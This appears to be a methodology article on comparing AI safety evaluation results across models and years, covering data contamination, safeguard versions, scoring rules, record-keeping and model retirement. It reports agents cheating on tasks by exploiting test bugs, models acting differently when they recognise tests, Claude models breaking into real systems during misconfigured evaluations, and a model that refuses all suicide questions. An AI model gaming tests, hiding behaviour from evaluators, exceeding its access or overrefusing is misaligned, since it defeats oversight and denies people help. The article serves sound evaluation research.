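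Published requests also become less useful as companies train new models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, which reports Anthropic's recent advice on evaluations, explains that a model may score well because it recognises questions from its training data. A company can also be mistaken about what it trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. Anthropic later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test set. The reported scores were still valid because they came from a semi-private set that the model hadn't trained on, but an evaluator who used the public puzzles would have been testing the model on its own training data.

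Most safety tests are probably vulnerable to the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% cover only risks that their designers defined in advance, for example by using a fixed list of prompts.

Anthropic recommends new and varied test data, but results on new data aren't directly comparable with earlier results. A team can therefore test on both old and new data. Suppose an old model gave harmful answers to 10% of 400 published requests and its successor does so for 4%. The team writes 400 new requests of the same kinds, and the successor gives harmful answers to 9% of them. If the old model gives harmful answers to about 10% of the new requests, the two sets are about equally difficult, and most of the apparent improvement is limited to requests that the successor may have seen in training. If the old model has been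 retired, the team can instead test an anchor model from before the original requests were published.

The refusal rate may also be the wrong measure to carry over. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input. Refusing is often the wrong thing to do. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. That model would score very well on a refusal test but fail to offer support or direct anyone to human help. A later model that answered these questions with care would appear less safe on the same test.

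Anthropic advises evaluators to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A company can lower the first rate by making its model refuse more requests of every kind. If the older evaluation included no harmless requests, evaluators can't rule out this explanation for a drop in harmful compliance.

Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, since people often extract harmful information gradually. According to Business Standard, Anthropic counts a simulated conversation as a failure if the model gives an inappropriate response at any point. Scores from these tests depend heavily on the number of turns. If every reply has an independent 3% chance of being inappropriate, a model fails 14% of five-turn conversations and 26% of ten-turn conversations. An evaluator can't compare either figure with the 3% from an old single-question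 test. But if the old log contains whole conversations, the evaluator can cut the longer ones off at five turns and compare those.

Anthropic advises evaluators to check AI graders against human experts, state the statistical uncertainty and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the results. Its separate guide for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple single-turn tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. Many existing refusal tests have far fewer than 1,000 items, and even 1,000 are too few to reliably detect a one-percentage-point change when the harmful-answer rate is near 10%.

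### The same model with different safeguards

A safety result may describe a model alone or a model with filters around it, and the model's name doesn't always show which. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test of hacking ability on Mythos therefore shows what Fable's underlying model can do, but not what a customer can get Fable to do.

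OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same model name, the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one a result came from. METR doesn't define "railfree", but it presumably means that some or all of the safeguards were removed.

Outside testers often work with such versions. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models with some of the safeguards outside the models disabled (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A member of the public couldn't have repeated the tests under the same conditions.

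Removing safeguards is a sensible way to find out how a model itself behaves and how much harm could follow if someone got past the filters. But comparing results obtained without safeguards to results obtained with them is misleading. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and its filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers, so 2% of requests produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. Its successor complies with 30%, but its filter blocks 95% of the harmful answers, so the figure falls to 1.5%. The new model is less safe on its own, but the system as a whole is slightly safer. An auditor who had only the first system's 2% and the second model's 30% would wrongly conclude that safety had fallen sharply.

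In *Claude Opus 4.8 Is Not Safer Than 4.7. Its Harness Is*, the blogger cozypet argues from Anthropic's results that Opus 4.8 on its own was less resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.7. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to cozypet, the safeguards around the model kept users safe, and Anthropic reported results both with and without them. The post is an opinion piece on a personal blog, so an auditor should take the figures from Anthropic. If cozypet is right, though, a company that runs Opus 4.8 without those safeguards can't rely on the results measured with them.

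How a tester reaches the model also matters. Anthropic's wellbeing guide tells researchers not to test through the API if they want to make claims about a consumer chatbot, because the test environment should match the one where the risk occurs. An old API result is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot of the same name, even for the month of the test.

### Cheating and other misbehaviour by agents

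Results for AI agents also depend on what the evaluator counts as success, as METR (2026) found in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

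METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The spread arises because a task's success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. If a model attempts one long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 70% when it counts as success and 50% when the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs. METR's fitted curve magnifies such differences because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the model. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

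The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's January rate of one doubling every 131 days, the leading models would take about 20 months to improve that much. An unreported change to the scoring rule between two runs could look like more than a year of progress.

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as instructed, but it can underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding loopholes, a skill of some interest to safety evaluators but not the one the tasks were designed to measure. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

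An old record of cheating shows that a model was willing to cheat in at least one situation. The cheating rate is much harder to carry over. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can influence how often a model cheats. If maintainers fix half the loopholes, an equally willing model will probably cheat less often.

Security measures can have a similar effect. Ryan reports that Anthropic has tightened its test environments after its own incidents and temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. If it resumes one of those tests without internet access, a model will have fewer ways to misbehave, so a lower rate of misbehaviour won't show that the model has improved.

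Evaluators also revise their scenarios to make them more realistic, because many models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic did this in an update to Petri, its tool for testing models in simulated conversations. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shared early results from tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an improved and expanded version of those tests. If a model behaves worse in a revised test, the reason may be that the revision removed the clues that had made it careful.

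Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test, so evaluators cannot assume that such recognition makes a model look safer than it is. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation and compared Mythos 5 with other models. Two of the other models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. These two models may have misbehaved because they thought nothing was at stake. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

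In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran controlled simulations to look for serious failures in models from six developers, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. It describes the results as a snapshot. Later readers can cite a failure in these simulations as proof that such behaviour was possible in 2026. They can't use it to estimate how often the model misbehaved in ordinary work, or assume that a model with no recorded failures was safe.

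### Rankings and trends

A ranking can stay correct even if all the scores behind it are wrong, as long as they are wrong by about the same amount. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a test that ranked models roughly correctly even though its scores were inaccurate. Models that often reasoned about what the test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. But models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so it remained useful for comparing them.

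"Tended to" allows for exceptions, and a ranking is more reliable for large gaps than for small ones. Test conditions also need to be the same for every model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends standardised settings for tests that compare models. Tests that look for a model's maximum ability can reasonably use different settings for each model, but their results are then harder to rank.

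A ranking becomes unreliable when a change affects one model more than the rest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If METR counted Sol's cheating as success, Sol would move far ahead of both models' published figures. Those figures would also rise if METR applied the new rule to every model, but probably by less, because Sol has a higher rate of detected cheating. An auditor should never place a figure calculated under one rule in a ranking based on another.

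Trends are more fragile than rankings because an error can grow over time. OpenAI points out that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. Suppose three generations of a model each misbehave in 10% of real situations, but behave perfectly in any test they recognise. If they recognise 10%, 30% and 50% of the tests, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 9%, 7% and 5%, even though their behaviour outside the tests hasn't improved. If models instead behave worse in tests they recognise, the measured rates will rise.

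Observing models in real use avoids some of these problems, but users and tasks change from month to month. OpenAI makes the comparison fairer by removing identifying details from a fixed set of real conversations and having different models continue each one from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model has to simulate the tools' responses, and a mistake in those responses can again reveal to the model being tested that the situation is artificial.

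### How system cards compare a model with its predecessor

The most widely read safety comparisons are in system cards, the documents in which companies report their testing of a new model. A card may give figures for the previous model beside those for the new one. The company may have rerun the old model or copied its figures from an earlier card. Readers can often get a hint by checking the old model's own card. If the two figures match to the decimal point, the company probably copied the old one, because reruns rarely match that exactly. If they differ, the company either reran the model or corrected something.

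The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains at least two kinds of comparison. One comes from an automated audit in which one model investigates another in simulated situations and a third model scores the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

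*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model. If Anthropic scored all of them, the seven-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A different investigator, judge or set of scenarios could still explain it. The audit is run entirely by software, so Anthropic could repeat the current version on its older models without recruiting anyone. The four figures are fully comparable only if it did. Cheema finds the card's wording on these results confusing and its disclosure incomplete, and also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount an improvement in the audit's other scores.

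The other comparison comes from a biology trial with human participants. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A trial like this is slow and expensive to repeat, so the Opus 5.5 figure probably comes from an earlier one, which may have had different teams and graders. The scenarios that thezvi describes had 16 participants each, so a few unusually able people could account for a good part of the difference. The result is reasonable evidence that Mythos 5.2 helps experts at least as much as Opus 5.5 does, but weak evidence that it nearly doubles the time saved.

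Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new and harder tests of the model's safeguards. These tests complicate comparison with older models, because any results for those models must come from new runs.

Anthropic also revised some of the card's figures after publication. On 17 February 2026, it lowered the model's score on HLE, a test of expert knowledge, from 53.1% to 53.0% because better cheating detection had found three more cases (Anthropic, 2026). In March, it updated the model's BrowseComp results for the same reason. The HLE change is trivial, but anyone who copies a predecessor's score from a card should use the latest edition and check that the new model's answers went through the same cheating detection.

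A correction may also reach one document before another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 originally gave the wrong results for the Claude Code Impossible Tasks test. Anthropic published the correct results in its addendum for Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, but didn't fix the original card until 2 September. During those four weeks, someone who took the older model's score from its own card and the newer model's from the addendum would have mistaken part of Anthropic's error for a change in the models.

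### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

An independent tester can avoid some of these problems by running every company's models itself. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with the chip company NVIDIA. They cover prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, cheating on tasks and risks to businesses. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and lets others examine and cite the results.

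The tracker uses the same tester and benchmarks for every model, so a difference between two companies' models is less likely to come from the companies' own testing methods. Gray Swan promises "rigorous, consistent comparisons", but doesn't specify in its announcement whether the prompts, tools, number of attempts and graders are identical for every model.

The announcement discloses even less about versions. It reports the lowest cheating rates in the first results, from 0.7% to 9.5%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but gives no snapshots, settings or run dates. The name Fable suggests that Gray Swan tested that model with the stricter of its two sets of safeguards, but the names of the OpenAI models don't indicate which safeguards were active.

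Gray Swan plans to add more benchmarks and models to its tracker. An average over 17 benchmarks won't be comparable to an average over 25, so results from a year apart should be compared on each benchmark separately. The company uses its community of more than 23,000 red teamers to find new attacks and turn them into benchmarks. If it adds new attacks to an existing benchmark, it will need to test the older models on them too.

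## What to record and preserve for later comparison

Peer-reviewed papers often leave out the same details as Gray Swan's announcement. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. The papers tested language models on jobs such as translating code or finding security flaws in it. Sixty-nine of them used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete enough to try reproducing the results.

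Only five of the 18 studies were complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues repeated most of them 30 times and counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within the 95% interval of their own results. No study passed on every figure. Two passed on most figures, and the other three failed on most or all.

Missing materials were the most common problem. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the study. Among the 18 that looked usable, six lacked files, six had problems with library versions, five had faults in their code and five relied on retired models. Some had more than one of these problems. Only model retirement was specific to commercial language models, so the researchers could have prevented most of the other problems.

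The papers often didn't contain the missing information either. Eight of the 85 didn't name the model used, and only 29 gave the temperature.

One study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly. In 15 repetitions, Angermeir and colleagues never got an average above 56%. The study hadn't specified a GPT-4 snapshot, so they had to choose one, and they also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. The choice of snapshot or the rebuilt software could explain the gap of at least 23.9 points, but nobody can now determine which one does.

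These papers come from one field and mostly measure capability, so the failure rate may differ for safety tests. But a safety score also depends on filters and often on a hosted grader, so researchers have more details to leave out. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the materials needed to check safety claims are routinely withheld, and that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible.

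### A minimum record

The table shows a record of one refusal test, with the question each entry could help answer later. The run and its values are invented, but the model and grader are real.

| Item | Example entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | claude-opus-4-5-20251101, both requested and returned; Anthropic's own API; 8 December 2026, 14:00 to 15:10 UTC | Which version answered, and was there a known fault that day? |
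| Settings | API version 2023-06-01; temperature 0; top-p left at the provider's default; reasoning off; limit of 4,096 tokens; one attempt per request; 600-second timeout | Did both runs ask for the same thing? |
| Code | Commit 4f9a2c7; lock file with the exact versions of 62 libraries | Did the prompts or the scoring change? |
| Dataset | 400 harmful and 50 harmless requests; hash beginning 9b3e71 | Are the requests the same? |
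| Container image | Stored copy; hash beginning c4d20a | Can the old code still run? |
| Grader | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14; temperature 0; full instructions stored | Could the grader explain the difference? |
| Raw answers | 449 replies with their stop reasons, and the grader's full replies | Would another grader reach the same verdicts? |
| Errors | 7 timeouts, of which 6 succeeded when resent; 1 harmful request never answered and left out; 3 filter stops counted as refusals | How much could missing answers change the score? |
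| Safeguards | Anthropic's standard filters; ordinary account with no exemptions; no system message | Does the result describe the model alone or the whole system? |
| Result | 36 harmful answers to 399 requests (9.0%); 2 of 50 harmless requests refused | What exactly did the percentage count? |

The first entry gives the model name twice because the name a team requests and the name the provider returns can differ. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of grader reliability, treats the two names as separate evidence. A team that used an alias should also record which model it pointed to, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) does for "deepseek-chat", which pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in July 2026. An alias without a run date is nearly useless later, yet *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found several papers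 that named a hosted model without giving a date.

A team can easily misreport its own settings. UK AISI's *Tasks*, a guide to Inspect, lists four places where a user can set the temperature: the test's code, a script that adapts the test, an environment variable stored in the project's settings file, and the command that starts the run. Each overrides the ones before it. A temperature stored in the settings file can therefore apply to a run without appearing in the command. Inspect can export the configuration a run used from its log to a file, which can be used to start a new run with the same settings. That file can't include defaults that the provider applies on its own servers, so the evaluator has to copy those from the provider's documentation on the day of the run.

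The record should also include the version of the provider interface. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and a related setting from the version dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes any of them. Running Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero therefore requires an earlier version of the interface.

A lock file lists the exact version of every library that the code uses. Chauvin and colleagues published one with their monitoring code, along with a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container image. Rebuilding the image from the same Dockerfile a year later may download newer software, so it's safer to keep the finished image as well.

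The hashes in the table are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so two teams can check that they have the same 450 requests by comparing hashes.

Teams most regret failing to keep the raw answers. *The Moving Target* (2026) measured how scores on trust benchmarks change across three generations of four open model families. The study stored only the total for each test, so nobody can compare two generations request by request or recalculate the statistics from individual answers. The researchers have since changed their software to keep every item. Raw answers need little storage. For a test like the one in the table, they would take up about seven megabytes even if every reply reached the limit.

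It also helps to keep each stage of the work in a separate file, first the answers, then the verdicts, then the table of results. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes such files as a one-way audit chain. If a correction changes the final percentage, a reader can trace the difference back to the verdicts that changed.

Safeguards are the hardest entry to fill in because providers rarely give their filters version numbers. The evaluator can at least record the account type, any exemptions and the usage policy in force on the day of the run, and keep the replies to the fixed test requests sent beforehand.

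### Repeatable probes for published papers

A written record can't show whether the model behind a name has changed since the run. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes that the conference require papers whose main claims rely on hosted models to include a small set of probes, a machine-readable record of how the researchers got their results, and a script that anyone could use to rerun the probes.

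The probes check properties that should stay the same, and the proposal gives three examples. A schema probe could prompt the model for an answer in a fixed format, such as a name and a date in labelled fields, and test whether a program can read the answer. A tool-call probe could prompt the model for the weather in Paris and test whether it calls the weather tool with "Paris" as the city. A refusal probe could repeat a request the model refused in the original study and check that it still refuses.

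When a result no longer replicates, the probes would help show whether the model changed or the new team's code has a mistake. Others can test the proposal's predictions that results will replicate more consistently and that people will find the cause of a failed replication faster.

The probes would miss many changes that matter for safety. Suppose an update makes a model comply with 3% of the harmful requests that it used to refuse. If a paper includes 20 refusal probes, there's a 54% chance that they include none of those requests. With 100 probes, the chance falls to about 5%, but nobody can estimate from one changed probe how far the full score has moved. A refusal probe can also pass even though the model now adds useful hints after refusing. Once the provider retires the model, the script returns only errors.

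According to the proposal, rerunning the probes will have a "bounded cost". If a script sends 20 probes ten times each and a typical reply takes 500 tokens, one run produces 100,000 tokens, which costs $1 at $10 per million tokens. Reasoning tokens could multiply that cost several times. Many full tests are also cheap. For four of their five studies, Angermeir and colleagues spent $30 to $40 per study on 30 repetitions, or little more than a dollar per run. Probes save the most money on long agent tests, where a full rerun can take weeks.

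A requirement also needs someone to enforce it. The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose code and data meet its standards. A year after the conferences, Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers with its "reusable" badge didn't meet the requirements. ICML could avoid some of these failures by having reviewers run the script once before publication to check that it at least works.

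*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that teams running long studies keep a fixed set of items with known properties and rerun it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or answer settings change. It also recommends rerunning the set on a schedule, such as every quarter.

### How MTEB keeps track of versions

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is one public benchmark that records versions throughout. It tests text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that software can search or group passages by meaning. These models don't write answers, so they can't refuse anything, but the benchmark's maintainers still have to compare scores from different years. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) explains how they do it.

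They version four things separately:

- **Tasks.** A task gets a new version when the method of evaluation changes, for example when the maintainers choose its sample differently.
- **Datasets.** Each task refers to one fixed revision of its data, usually on Hugging Face. The maintainers move to a new revision when they find duplicates or wrong labels.
- **Models.** Each result refers to a particular set of weights or a particular version of a provider's interface.
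- **Code.** The package has release numbers that are supposed to show whether an update will break older uses.

Each result on MTEB's public leaderboard records the versions of the code, data and model that produced it. Anyone who submits a model must also provide a reference implementation, because small differences in how people run a model can spoil a comparison. The BGE models scored much lower in MTEB's own runs than their developers had reported, until the maintainers added support for prefixes (short text placed before the input).

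Chung and colleagues acknowledge that, for hosted models, the system relies on the provider to keep serving the same version. They also admit that they sometimes made breaking changes in releases numbered as minor updates, which confused regular users, so release numbers alone are not a reliable guide to what changed.

A safety benchmark could record the same four kinds of version as MTEB, but it would also need to record the versions of the grader and the safeguards. MTEB doesn't need these two because it scores models with fixed calculations and doesn't test filters.

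### Answers and test items that must stay private

A team can't always publish the record it keeps. Raw answers from a refusal test may include working instructions for a crime, and agent logs may contain passwords or personal details. Private test items lose much of their value once a company can train on them.

A team that withholds the text can still publish each item's identifier, broad category, verdict, stop reason and token count. Outsiders can use these to recalculate the score, find missing replies and compare two models item by item. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* comes with material of this kind, including 485 task records that contain no text and a way to repeat some of its statistics from metadata alone. But readers can't regrade the answers without the text, so they still have to trust the verdicts.

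Hashes can provide some of that trust. If a team publishes the hash of its full log with the report, it can show the log to an auditor three years later, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered it. The hash doesn't prove that the log was complete or accurate when it was hashed. It can also leak information about short texts. If a team hashes each verdict separately, a reader can hash the words "harmful" and "refused" and see which hash matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to each text before hashing it and keeping the string secret, though it will need the string to verify the hashes later.

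People outside the team need access to the full log to check the grading. A government institute or a university archive could hold it and admit researchers who explain their purpose and agree not to copy harmful passages. This takes staff time, and the archive becomes a target for theft. A sensible compromise is to publish the harmless items, give approved researchers the harmful answers, and let researchers run new graders on the most dangerous answers, such as detailed biological instructions, without downloading them.

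Private archives also need an owner and a review date. Angermeir and colleagues found that one paper had a badge for making its materials available, but the materials had disappeared because the repository had expired.

### What providers could preserve

Evaluators control most of the record, but not the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of those with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

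Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still use the model in the Claude app and researchers can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 largely because of the model's character and popularity, and it hasn't promised the same access to other models.

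Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. One commenter doubted this in a discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* on the forum LessWrong, arguing that most of the cost probably comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month should take very little computing power unless its software is hard to restore.

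Both points can be right, because Anthropic is describing models that the public can use at any time, and evaluators need much less access. A provider could reopen each retired model for a week twice a year and let researchers book time to run anchors. Engineers would still have to keep the old serving software working or adapt the model to new machines, which might slightly change its answers. If the reopened model ran behind current filters, its refusal rate would no longer describe the old system.

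The security objection is stronger for some models than for others. Attackers may already know how to get past an old model's refusals, and nobody is likely to keep improving its defences. Requiring people to apply for access reduces that risk. An old model usually adds little to the dangerous capabilities of newer public models, but a version without safeguards needs tighter control. Stored weights can also be stolen. Giving a copy to an outside institution would protect against the company's closure, but it would create a second place from which the weights could be stolen.

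Providers could also make change notices more useful. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in the model list that programs can request from its interface, so teams can check for retirements automatically. But the gap in traceability that Abraham and Bucknall found remains. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies and found the same gap at all 13.

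Longer notice would probably help evaluators as well. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of changes that open-source developers made to move their programs off retired models and interfaces. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's retirements, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may itself have made developers plan ahead. Some of the late changes were also to programs nobody was using.

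Kim suggests that providers put a warning in every response from a model they plan to retire, since an emailed notice may go to someone who has left the project. This would take little effort and raise no obvious security problem.

### A calendar for the last two months

An evaluator who misses a model's shutdown can no longer rerun that model as an anchor for comparison, whereas a developer can restore a program by switching to another model. Some programs in Kim's study also hid the failure, including a dog breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down. An evaluation harness that turned errors into apologies could send them to the grader, which would probably count them as refusals.

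Providers can give little notice before retiring a model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. A team that uses Opus 4.5 as an anchor and GPT-4.1 as its grader would have eight fewer days, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

| Date | Days left for Opus 4.5 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November | 60 | List every test that uses the model, including any where it is the grader. |
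| By 7 December | 46 | Choose a new anchor and a new grader. Run 50 old requests to confirm that the old set-up still works. |
| 8 to 18 December | 45 to 35 | Run Opus 4.5 twice on the current version of the test, and once on any new version that is nearly ready. Run the new anchor and at least one other model in the same way. |
| By 8 January | 14 | Grade all the answers with both graders. Have people label a sample. |
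| By 11 January | 11 | Export the logs. Ask a colleague to recalculate the published score from the archive on another computer. |
| 14 January | 8 | GPT-4.1 closes. |
| 15 to 21 January | 7 to 1 | Resend any requests whose answers turned out to be missing, and mark them as graded only by the new grader. |
| 22 January | 0 | Opus 4.5 retires. |

Anthropic lets customers download a list of their usage by model and access key, which can reveal a test that someone set up and forgot. The two runs in December show how much the score varies when nothing has changed. The team should keep the human-labelled answers, because it can use them to test every later grader too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled items this way to tell whether the grader or the tested system has changed.

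The colleague's check on 11 January is easy to skip over the holidays, but it's the best way to find a missing file while both models are still available. Logs on a provider's server also need to be checked while they are still accessible, since OpenAI's Evals platform had its own closing date.

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. A team that uses the model as an anchor can spread its work over those six months, finishing a planned revision of the test and running GPT-5.1 on both versions before the retirement date.

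A team that learns only on the last day that a model is being retired should run the current version of its test on that model and save every answer. The team can choose a new grader and label the answers later.
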